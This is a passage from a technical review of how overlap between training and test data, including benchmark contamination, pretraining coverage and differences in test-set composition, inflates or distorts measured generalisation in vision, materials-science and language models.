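A similar problem affects research on domain generalisation, which aims to train models on several domains so that they work on a new one. In PACS, a popular benchmark, the domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three of these and test on the fourth, which is supposed to be new to the model. But they usually start from a backbone, a network already trained on a much larger collection, and that collection may include the test domain.

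For years, the usual backbone was a network pretrained on ImageNet. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that this pretraining accounted for performance that people credited to the benchmark's training domains. They compared fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network, with linear probing, which adjusts only the last layer. Fine-tuning makes more use of the training domains, so it should normally perform better.

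On PACS, linear probing got 97.7% of the photographs right and fine-tuning 97.4%. On sketches, which look much less like ImageNet, linear probing got 45.9% right and fine-tuning 77.1%. On OfficeHome, a benchmark of everyday objects, linear probing was better on average, by 67.9% to 65.5%. In most cases, the more a test domain resembled ImageNet, the better linear probing did relative to fine-tuning. This suggests that a good score on photographs was weak evidence of what a model had learned from paintings, cartoons and sketches.

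Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or using backbones pretrained without labels. With such backbones, fine-tuning beat linear probing again, which they interpret as a sign of less leakage. That inference is weaker, because a backbone pretrained without labels may be a poor basis for a one-layer classifier. These backbones have also often been trained on ImageNet's images, so the overlap in genre remains even if the overlap in labels is gone.

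By 2025, the leading methods had moved to CLIP backbones, which were pretrained on far broader data. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues therefore split the test data instead of changing the backbone. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of each test picture and its correct label. They dropped pictures that scored below 0.15, where too many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the answer was often written in the picture. Of the remaining pictures, those above 0.21 went into an "in-pretraining" set and the others into an "out-of-pretraining" set.

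The table shows average accuracy across five benchmarks. CLIPood and MIRO + MPA are methods designed for domain generalisation, and the last row shows a model that was also trained on data from the test domain.

| Model | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| MIRO + MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
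| Trained on the test domain too | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the backbone learned in pretraining. They are largely right, but the names of the two sets overstate what the score measures. It measures how well CLIP already matches a picture to its label, not whether similar pictures were in its training data. They also found that a test picture's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. Some pictures in the second set are also difficult in themselves, for example because the object is small. The model trained on the test domain scored 15 points lower on the second set than on the first, more than half of CLIPood's drop of almost 28 points.

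Results on individual benchmarks help to separate difficult pictures from unfamiliar ones. On OfficeHome's out-of-pretraining pictures, CLIPood got 63.9%, slightly more than the 61.9% of the model trained on the test domain, so these pictures seem to be difficult for both models. On the out-of-pretraining pictures in TerraIncognita, a benchmark of wildlife-camera pictures, CLIPood got 19.9% and the model trained on the test domain got 83.2%. Those pictures are learnable, but neither CLIP's pretraining nor training on other camera locations had prepared CLIPood for them.

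Retraining CLIP without a domain would be a cleaner test, but it takes a lot of computation. The roughly 28 models in the LAION-Natural study took about 8,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to save computation by making an existing CLIP model forget a domain instead. They trained its image encoder until a classifier couldn't tell DomainNet pictures from random noise, while continuing ordinary training on 595,000 other captioned images. Compared with the ordinary training alone, this lowered accuracy on DomainNet's sketches from 57.2% to 45.5%.

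However, the method also lowered accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 52.0% to 48.8%, and average accuracy on 33 other datasets from 49.7% to 45.5%. A model that has learned to treat drawings as noise may also differ from one that was never trained on drawings. The method gives a rough idea of how much a model relies on a domain, but it can't replace retraining without that domain.

Son and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and scored how far each of the 33 datasets was from ImageNet. The model generally did worse on datasets that were further away, with a correlation of −0.76. The score combined how different the pictures looked with how unfamiliar the class names were. The pictures alone gave a correlation of only −0.10, and the class names alone −0.61. How different a test set looks may therefore be a poor guide to how hard it will be.

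### Leaving out an element or a crystal type

In materials science, the domain shared by the training and test data can be much harder to recognise than a drawing. Researchers train models to predict properties of crystals, such as formation energy, which is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. To show that a model generalises, they often leave a whole group of materials out of the training data and test on that group. This looks like a strict test because the model has seen no material from the group.

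In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests on three large databases of computed materials. In each test, they left out one group of materials and trained on the rest. A group contained all materials with a given element, with any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or with a given crystal symmetry, defined at three levels of detail. They skipped groups with fewer than 200 materials.

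They scored predictions by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true value for a material, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average true value in the test group. A perfect model scores 1. A model that is no better than always predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Most of the tests were easy. On the Materials Project database, ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, scored above 0.95 in 85% of the leave-one-element-out tests. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so in 68%. The symmetry tests were easier still, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for every space group, the most detailed of the three symmetry levels. Li and colleagues point out that a cubic crystal no longer counts as cubic once it is slightly distorted. Removing all cubic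 crystals therefore leaves many near-cubic ones in the training data.

The clearest exceptions were hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. ALIGNN's $R^2$ was below zero for hydrogen and fluorine. Its predicted formation energies were systematically too high for hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but they still had correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 with the true values, so the model could be useful for ranking these materials. The errors came mainly from the chemistry of the compounds rather than their crystal structure. No single property of the elements explains these errors. Chlorine and bromine also attract electrons strongly, yet ALIGNN scored above 0.96 on both.

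To find out why most tests were easy, Li and colleagues reduced each model's internal representation of the materials to a two-dimensional map and measured how densely the training materials lay around each test material. When they left magnesium out of one database, 76% of the magnesium compounds still landed in regions that the training data covered well. When they left out oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds landed outside those regions, with an $R^2$ close to 0, while the few inside them had an $R^2$ above 0.9. Most of the 700 tests consisted largely of materials in well-covered regions, while the tests with poor results consisted mainly of materials outside them.

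This is partly circular, because a model that has learned to predict magnesium compounds well may place them near familiar ones for that reason. But the result also appeared on a map built from the fixed chemical and structural descriptors that the decision trees use. With the entire fifth row of the periodic table left out, 93% of the test materials were still in covered regions. Density on the map also predicts errors only on average, so it can't reliably show whether the prediction for a particular material will be good.

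The finding bears on a prominent claim. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, credited their GNoME models with "emergent out-of-distribution capabilities", and one of their examples was discovering materials with more than four different elements. Li and colleagues trained models on materials with up to four elements and tested them on materials with five or more, and 92% of the test materials lay in covered regions. A model that has learned how pairs and triples of elements interact already knows much of what it needs for five. Simple decision trees can do this too, so it isn't good evidence for an ability that only emerges in very large neural networks. (GNoME's authors also cite success on new tasks, such as predicting how atoms move, which this test doesn't address.)

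Whether an element is new to a model also depends on how the model describes elements. ALIGNN and the decision trees receive facts such as an element's electronegativity and its row and column in the periodic table, so they can treat magnesium as similar to calcium. LLM-Prop, a language model that reads a text description of each crystal, has to work from the element's symbol. It did well on in-domain tests but was the worst of the five models in most of the leave-one-element-out tests it took. Every model had the same training and test materials, but the test required much more extrapolation from LLM-Prop.

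New data from a familiar source can also be harder to predict than compounds containing an element absent from the training data. Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) trained models on the 2018 version of Materials Project and tested them on compounds added by 2021. Performance could degrade severely, even though the new compounds came from the same database.

Partial exposure to an otherwise unfamiliar element can greatly reduce a model's error on it. *Transfer Learning from Homogeneous to Heterogeneous* describes a model for molybdenum alloys that contain small amounts of a second element, the dopant. The average energy error was 77 meV per atom when the fine-tuning data strictly excluded the dopant, and 20 meV per atom under a relaxed split that allowed partial exposure to it. The paper rightly warns that the relaxed split doesn't test the model on unseen elements, but a reader who saw only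 the phrase "leave-one-dopant-out" could easily assume it does.

The choice of test can reverse the conclusion about whether more training data helps. Li and colleagues found that errors on the materials with five or more elements fell steadily as the training set grew. But in the largest of the three databases, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million hydrogen-free materials made the error on hydrogen compounds about five times larger. A developer who tested only on the materials with five or more elements would conclude that more data of the same kind improves generalisation to new chemistry, which was not true for hydrogen.

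## Language-model benchmarks whose tasks are already in the training text

It is hard to name anything that was absent from a large language model's training, whereas materials scientists can at least delete every compound that contains hydrogen from their training data. Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next word across much of the public web. They then post-train it on example requests with good answers, and often afterward on problems whose solutions a program can check.

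Almost every benchmark is external to the training data, but benchmark questions cover school mathematics, programming exercises and medical exams, which the web also covers at length, and they often come from websites. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't remove a domain and retrain the model, as researchers did when they retrained CLIP without drawings.

Developers try to keep test questions out of the training data, usually by searching for long stretches of identical text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for 13 matching words in a row, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for 50 matching characters. Such filters miss semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same content as a test item but different wording. Training on these duplicates is called soft contamination.

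### Searching a training corpus for equivalent tasks

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test items. Olmo 3 is one of the few capable models whose developers publish their training data. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. This definition is broad because it includes more general problems that contain the test problem as a special case.

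Researchers computed embeddings for a 1% sample of the pretraining text, all of the post-training data, and two programming benchmarks, MBPP (short Python exercises for beginners) and CodeForces (competition problems). For each test problem, they took candidates from the 0.1% of texts with the most similar embeddings in each of five training datasets. The language model Gemini 3 Flash judged whether 100 candidates per dataset were semantic duplicates of the problem, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs it flagged. Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate among their 100 closest matches per dataset.

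Spiesberger and colleagues also labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the first judge. The judge identified at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Among pairs where the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, it missed 30% of those from CodeForces and 17% of those from MBPP. They conclude that their figures are lower bounds.

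The share of problems with at least one duplicate may be overstated, because a few false alarms can add up. On MBPP, the first judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of unrelated pairs. If such errors were independent, a problem with 100 unrelated candidates would get at least one false flag with probability $1 - 0.955^{100} \approx 0.99$. The second judge should remove many of these, but the results for the single closest match are more reliable. That match was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP problems and 28% of CodeForces problems. The finding for MBPP therefore holds up well, but the 76% figure for CodeForces is less certain.

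Most of these duplicates were probably written independently of the benchmarks. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have done without having heard of MBPP. Text filters catch few such duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reconstructed several published filters, which together removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. Some developers now compare meaning as well. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items that combines exact matching, near-duplicate search and semantic assessment.

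ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and owns which pet. The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of these puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, even though the Olmo team reported a ZebraLogic score. The team has since fixed the error. An earlier version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, gave the figure as 70%, which is the share for puzzles with grids of four by four or larger.

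The copies may not have raised the score by much. Olmo 3 scored 18% on ZebraLogic after the first stage of post-training and 28.4% after the second. The search found no copies in the second stage's data. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 32.9%, so even if the copies caused all of that last increase, they added only 4.5 points.

### Training on half a benchmark

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the benefit of having seen the test items from the benefit of having seen the same kind of task. They continued pretraining GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on either a test set or an equally large set of other examples from the same dataset, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary training examples. On news summaries, its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, rose from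 27.2 to 29.8 in both cases. In question answering, seeing the test items tended to help more than seeing other items.

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Olmo 3. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned the model on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items of both halves and on a related benchmark. The benchmarks they split were MBPP, ZebraLogic and the murder mysteries from MuSR. A program writes each mystery from a tree of facts about two suspects. To make a semantic duplicate of a mystery, they generated a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing the facts about the innocent suspect. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the reasoning for each training item.

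The related benchmarks were True Detective (detective puzzles) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval (Python functions) for MBPP. "Similar text" means the non-duplicate items in Olmo 3's post-training data with the closest embeddings. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Trained half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
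| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MuSR | Similar text | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates, paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar text | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
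| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar text | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The MuSR result is the most striking. Accuracy on the other half rose by more than 20 points, as much as on the half the model had trained on. The fine-tuning data contained no duplicates of that other half, so even a perfect filter that checked for them would have let everything through. The gain came from practice on mysteries by the same generator, together with Claude's worked reasoning. (With a weaker model writing the reasoning, the gains were about 16 points.)

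Results on the other two benchmarks were less clear. Paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped the model, and puzzles that the team had shuffled, moved to new subjects and paraphrased all at once made it worse. About half of ZebraLogic was already in the model's training data, so its "other half" wasn't new either.

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalisation" for the overall pattern, in which training on some items of a benchmark improves performance on the rest of it but not on related benchmarks. The evidence for the second part is weak. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on True Detective, so a modest improvement in solving mysteries might not change its score. ARC-Challenge has little to do with logic grids. Of the three, only HumanEval tests nearly the same skill as the training items at a difficulty where improvement would be visible, and its score rose by 11.7 points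 after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP. The gain is a little over twice its standard error, so it could be partly luck, but it suggests that practice on varied solutions to common exercises can teach a model something about programming in general.

The results for similar text also give only limited support to the team's view that duplicates, and not just related topics, produce the gains. Olmo 3 had already trained on this text, so a second round would not show how much it had helped the first time. For MuSR, even the closest matches the team found in the corpus did not resemble the benchmark's mysteries.

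The team also tried to test a realistic proportion of duplicates. From the MBPP results, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on 10,000 ordinary examples and the other on the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. After ten passes through the data, the versions trained with duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than those trained without them. For Olmo 3, the two versions did not differ after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse.

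A share of one in twenty training examples is realistic for tasks like MBPP's, whose exercises are widespread, but high for murder mysteries like MuSR's, which had no duplicates in the corpus. The experiment gives a fair idea of what happens when a developer's data happen to contain many tasks like a benchmark's, but less evidence of how often that happens.

### Where reinforcement-learning problems come from

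Mathematics benchmarks often contain problems that are already in the training text. Many developers now improve a model's reasoning by giving it problems with known answers and rewarding correct solutions, and dozens of teams have published collections of such problems. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced where the problems in 13 of these collections came from. They went through the collections and the older datasets they drew on in order of release, and recorded where each problem first appeared. They used embeddings to match reworded problems and checked those matches by hand. When too many problems remained untraced, they looked for a missing source and started again.

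More than 99.7% of the final set of about 1.45 million problems came from just 20 original sources. Two of these, Chinese school exercises and olympiad problems, account for 44% of the total. A team that trains on one collection and validates on another will therefore often use problems from the same sources for both.

Huang and colleagues also compared the collections with 14 mathematics benchmarks and found 36,148 leaked items, counting only pairs with a similarity of at least 90%. Some collections included whole benchmarks, such as Omni-MATH and HARP, as training data. Other leaks were less obvious. One training problem asks for the maximum number of moves in a game that ends with the number $2^n$ in one cell, and gives the answer as

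$$2\sum_{i=0}^{8}\binom{n}{i} - 1.$$

A problem in the benchmark IMO-AnswerBench adds a genie to the original story and sets $n = 40$. Putting 40 into the formula gives the benchmark's answer, 200,293,447. The wording, question and answer all differ from the original, but a model that has memorized the formula only has to do the arithmetic.

Huang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on two of the collections, with and without the leaked problems. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was slightly higher without them in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. On an eighth benchmark, MATH-500, which they used to choose the best version of each model, accuracy was lower without them in three of the four. They suggest that leaked problems may be noisy or hard to learn from. Many of them may also have been in Qwen3's pretraining data, which aren't public. And the cleaned collections still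 contained hundreds or thousands of other competition problems from the same sources, so the models still trained on similar problems.

### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) coined the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, for example by adding question-and-answer data to the pretraining text. The training data need not include any test items. Developers can do this deliberately. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a fast classifier to recognise the top 10%, and keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the text.

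To see how much this matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted each model's accuracy $A$ with

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

where $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is then the lead of the newer models at equal computation. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After the team had fine-tuned every model on the same large set of multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems, it was half a point on both, too small to distinguish from zero.

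Memorised test items could in principle explain the original lead, but a second experiment makes that unlikely. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no lead under that method, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the team presented the same questions with four lettered options. If they had learned the answers to these questions, they would have led under both methods, so the lead came from having learned to take multiple-choice tests.

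In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The average correlation between the benchmarks' model rankings (Kendall's $\tau$, where 1 is perfect agreement) rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Unequal prior training on the benchmarks' tasks seems to have caused much of the earlier disagreement.

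Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to reasoning models. They trained each model on one solved example and then on the benchmark's own questions without answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Before this training, fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model beat the original by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the gap almost vanished. Wang and Heckel infer that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. However, their method is also a form of reinforcement learning, so the original model may have caught up by getting some of the training that the others had already had. The result does show that most of the gap can be closed with little additional training. A model trained on the outputs of the much stronger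 DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead.

An unfamiliar benchmark can also understate a model's ability. On a benchmark of hospital diagnoses, Wang and Heckel found that models did poorly before fine-tuning and about as well as doctors after it. A low score on an unfamiliar benchmark may therefore partly reflect its format.

### When coverage is a benefit

Someone who just wants a useful model need not worry about this overlap. If a company's programmers mostly ask for short, routine functions, a model that has seen thousands of them will serve them well, and its raw MBPP score will predict this better than a score discounted for coverage. On this view, a developer should try to include every common task in the training data, and the finding that Olmo 3's corpus covers all of MBPP is good news.

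Several researchers who study these effects accept much of this argument. Palavalli and colleagues don't count practice on other examples of a task as contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare such practice to training at altitude, which the organisers of the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City didn't ban. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt say that testing models as they come remains useful for judging whether they are ready to deploy. Spiesberger and colleagues call the argument valid, but want developers who rely on it to say so.

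The argument does support the claim that a model works on new items from domains it has trained on. It doesn't cover exact copies of test items, because no user will ask for the particular ZebraLogic puzzles in the test set. It also assumes that the training data cover users' requests about as well as they cover the benchmark, which can be false when developers choose data to resemble benchmarks. Newer models led by 7 points on MMLU, but when the questions had no lettered options, the lead shrank to less than one point, again too small to distinguish from zero. People rarely give a chatbot four options to choose from, so most of that lead was of little use to them.

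Because the training corpus covers every MBPP exercise, a high MBPP score doesn't show how well a model would do on programming problems unlike any in the corpus. Nor does a higher score show that one model was built by a better method than another, since it may have had more practice on similar tasks. That may not matter to a company choosing a model for immediate use, but a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method improves reasoning has to give the competing models the same practice first.

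## Why an external test set can be easier than the in-domain one

When a model does better on an external test set than on its in-domain test set, the reason is often that the external set contains a larger share of easy material. Shared sources and genres can explain why the model does well on the external set, but not why it does better there than in-domain.

### Composition effect and shift loss

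Suppose developers train a classifier to tell AI-written texts from human ones, using equal amounts of news, encyclopaedia text, forum posts and fiction. On the in-domain test set, which has the same mix, it gets 96% of the news right, 94% of the encyclopaedia text, 82% of the forum posts and 76% of the fiction, for an average of 87.0%. On another team's external test set it scores 93.0%, so it seems to do better on other people's data than on its developers' own.

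But 60% of the external set is news and the other 40% is encyclopaedia text. If the classifier were exactly as accurate on these texts as on the developers' own news and encyclopaedia text, it would score

$$0.6 \times 96 + 0.4 \times 94 = 95.2.$$

Replacing the forum posts and fiction with more of the easy genres should therefore have raised the score by 8.2 points, from 87.0% to 95.2%. This increase is the composition effect, the part of a score difference caused by one test set containing more easy material. The actual score was 93.0%. The 2.2-point shortfall is the shift loss, the part caused by the test data differing from the training data when the genre mix is the same. The external score is 6 points higher overall, even though the classifier does slightly worse on texts of the same genres.

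For the general case, let $w_g$ be the share of genre $g$ in the in-domain test set and $a_g$ the model's accuracy on it there. Let $v_g$ and $b_g$ be the share and accuracy for the same genre in the external set. Then

$$\sum_g v_g b_g - \sum_g w_g a_g = \underbrace{\sum_g (v_g - w_g)\,a_g}_{\text{composition effect}} - \underbrace{\sum_g v_g\,(a_g - b_g)}_{\text{shift loss}}.$$

The calculation requires only the overall score and the genre shares, not the external accuracy for each genre. The shares are easy to count in datasets that record the genre of every item, such as MultiNLI.

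Reweighting requires an in-domain accuracy for every genre in the external set. If the other team had included recipes, the developers would have had no accuracy for them. This problem doesn't arise in the example because every genre in the external set was also in the training data. For the same reason, the 93.0% isn't evidence of how the classifier would do on an unseen genre. It also isn't evidence of how the classifier would do on forum posts or fiction from a new source.

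The shift loss is what remains after accounting for the composition effect, so it depends on how finely we sort the items. Suppose the external news reports are longer than the developers' own, and long reports are easier to classify. Sorting by genre alone would miss this advantage, so the shift loss would look smaller than it is and could even come out negative.

### Training a second model on the external data

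Often nobody has recorded the genres, or the external set contains genres that the in-domain set lacks. Another way to find out how hard the external set is would be to train a second model on similar data and test it on that set.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) describe this approach in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, such as coming from another hospital. They wanted to know how much performance each of these shifts costs. The ordinary result comes from a model that learned from the training domains and faces the test domains. They discuss several baselines to compare it with, including these three:

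| Baseline | Model learns from | Model faces |
|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Training domains | Held-back items from the training domains |
| Test-to-test | Test domains | Held-back items from the test domains |
| Mixed-to-test | Both | Held-back items from the test domains |

The train-to-train baseline is the usual in-domain score. On a WILDS tumour-detection task, a standard model got 93.2% right on held-out images from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% on images from a new hospital. The 23-point gap equals the loss caused by the shift only if the two sets of images are equally hard in themselves. If the new hospital's images were easier, the gap would understate the loss, and if they were easy enough, the model would score higher on them than on the in-domain images.

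The test-to-test baseline avoids this problem because both models are tested on the same kind of items, so difficulty cancels out. But it requires a lot of labelled data from the test domain, which researchers often lack. The mixed-to-test baseline needs less because it adds only some test-domain data to the training set, though the resulting model may perform worse than one trained on plenty of such data. In their study of CLIP, Teterwak and colleagues included the test domain in one model's training data, and that model served the same purpose.

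Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, trained the language model BERT on each of twelve datasets and tested it on all the datasets for the same task. They cut the datasets for each task to the same size so that none had the advantage of more training data. For three of the twelve training sets, BERT did better on the test set of another dataset than on the in-domain one. The last column shows how well BERT did on that external test set when it was trained on data from the same dataset.

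| Training data | External set | Own test set | External set score | After training on the external dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | QASC | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| CommonsenseQA | SciQ | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| NewsQA | SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| WNLI | QNLI | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

The model trained on CommonsenseQA scored 35 points higher on QASC than on its own test set, but 8 points lower than a model trained on QASC. In all four rows, the external set was easier for BERT, but training on a different dataset still lowered its score there. Pokharel and Agrawal left the cause of these reversals open, but differences in difficulty would account for them. The last row is the least reliable because its test sets have only 146 items each, so the rise from 0.42 to 0.47 could easily be chance.

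### Separating familiar from unfamiliar material

The composition formula assigns each item to a genre and treats every genre as either present or absent, but real datasets overlap to varying degrees. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) introduced a decomposition for this situation, called DISDE, in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*.

Call the training population $P$ and the external population $Q$. Let $a_P(x)$ be the model's expected accuracy on an item with features $x$ in the training population, and $a_Q(x)$ the same in the external one. DISDE builds a third, shared population $S$ from the kinds of item that are reasonably common in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ say how common items like $x$ are in each population, then

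$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is close to zero whenever either one is. Cai and colleagues work with the average penalty for errors, but the same steps apply to accuracy, where the difference between the two scores splits into

$$\big(E_S[a_P]-E_P[a_P]\big) + E_S[a_Q-a_P] + \big(E_Q[a_Q]-E_S[a_Q]\big).$$

The first term is the change in accuracy when moving from the full training mix to the shared material. The second term compares accuracy on the same kinds of item in the two populations, so it reflects changes in how items relate to their labels. The third term is the change in accuracy when moving from the shared material to the full external mix, including items that were rare or absent in training.

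In the example with four genres, suppose the classifier loses 2.2 points on both news and encyclopaedia text. With genre as the only feature, the terms are about +8.1, −2.2 and +0.1, which again add up to 6 points. The last term is tiny because every genre in the external set also appears in the training data. If the other team had added recipes and the classifier had failed on them, the loss would have appeared in that term.

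To estimate the terms, a researcher trains a domain classifier to give the probability $\pi(x)$ that an item $x$ comes from the external set rather than the training set. With equal numbers of items from both datasets, weighting training items by $\pi(x)$ and external items by $1-\pi(x)$ makes each dataset represent the shared population. This fails if the classifier is always right, because the datasets then have no overlap to compare.

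Cai and colleagues used DISDE to find possible improvements to a model that predicts employment from census data. They also used it on satellite images, where it helped explain why some methods of adapting a model to new data didn't work.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Genre makes a large difference to real detectors of AI-written text. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *C-HAT-Bench*, took 5,000 human texts in Chinese from five genres and had six language models continue, fill in, rewrite or imitate them. They then tested 17 existing detectors on whole documents. Human texts in the five genres had almost the same average length, so length is unlikely to explain the differences in AUROC between them. Here are three of the detectors:

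| Detector | Law | Encyclopaedia | Questions and answers | News | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecDetect | 0.958 | 0.875 | 0.868 | 0.790 | 0.675 |
| BLOOMZ-3B | 0.837 | 0.874 | 0.858 | 0.894 | 0.594 |
| Binoculars | 0.801 | 0.736 | 0.702 | 0.662 | 0.809 |

Law was generally the easiest genre, while literature and news were usually the hardest. Yang and colleagues suggest that the fixed vocabulary and conventions of legal writing make traces of machine generation easier to spot, whereas human literary writing varies so much that it overlaps with machine writing. That is plausible, but each genre in the benchmark comes from a single source, so law could also have been easier because of something particular to these court documents.

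A change in composition could also reverse a ranking. BLOOMZ-3B is far ahead of Binoculars on news and far behind on literature, so an external set of news reports and one of novels would lead to opposite conclusions about which detector generalises better. (The composition formula applies exactly to accuracy but only roughly to AUROC, which also compares items from different genres with each other.)

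How easy a genre is also depends on the model. When Yang and colleagues trained a detector on one genre at a time, the version trained on questions and answers classified 61.8% of the legal texts correctly, while the version trained on news classified at least 86.1% of the texts correctly in every other genre. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the test items' labels to set each decision threshold.

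In several studies, detectors did better on held-out material than on in-domain material. *HACo-Det* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to paraphrase passages in 11,200 human-written news reports, stories, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, then tested whether detectors could find the machine-written words. Many of the detectors relied on simple statistics, such as how probable each word is, and needed training data only to set a threshold. Most of these did better on news and stories after training on the other genres than they did on the mixed in-domain test set. Su and colleagues suggest that papers and Wikipedia articles are longer and more varied, which makes it easier to generalise from them to more uniform texts.

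Part of the gain comes from the metric, macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and depends on how common the classes are. The news reports and stories contain more machine-written text than the collection as a whole, and random guessing also scored higher on them, rising from 0.433 to 0.465. LRR, one of the statistical detectors, rose by the same amount, from 0.475 in-domain to 0.507 on stories. Some detectors gained more, but none of the statistical ones worked well on any genre, and their AUROC for individual words stayed between 0.47 and 0.53. The one detector that worked well, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, scored 0.831 in-domain and lower on every held-out genre.

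When Su and colleagues held out a text generator instead of a genre, DeBERTa scored higher on texts by Llama 3 (0.854), which it had not trained on, than it did in-domain (0.831). They attribute such gains to the training data from GPT-4o models, whose heavier changes may be easier to learn from, but Llama 3's texts were probably just easier than average. The in-domain score covers all four generators, including GPT-4o, which was the hardest when held out (0.768). DeBERTa averaged 0.811 over the four held-out generators, so holding out a generator seems to have lowered its score by about 2 points.

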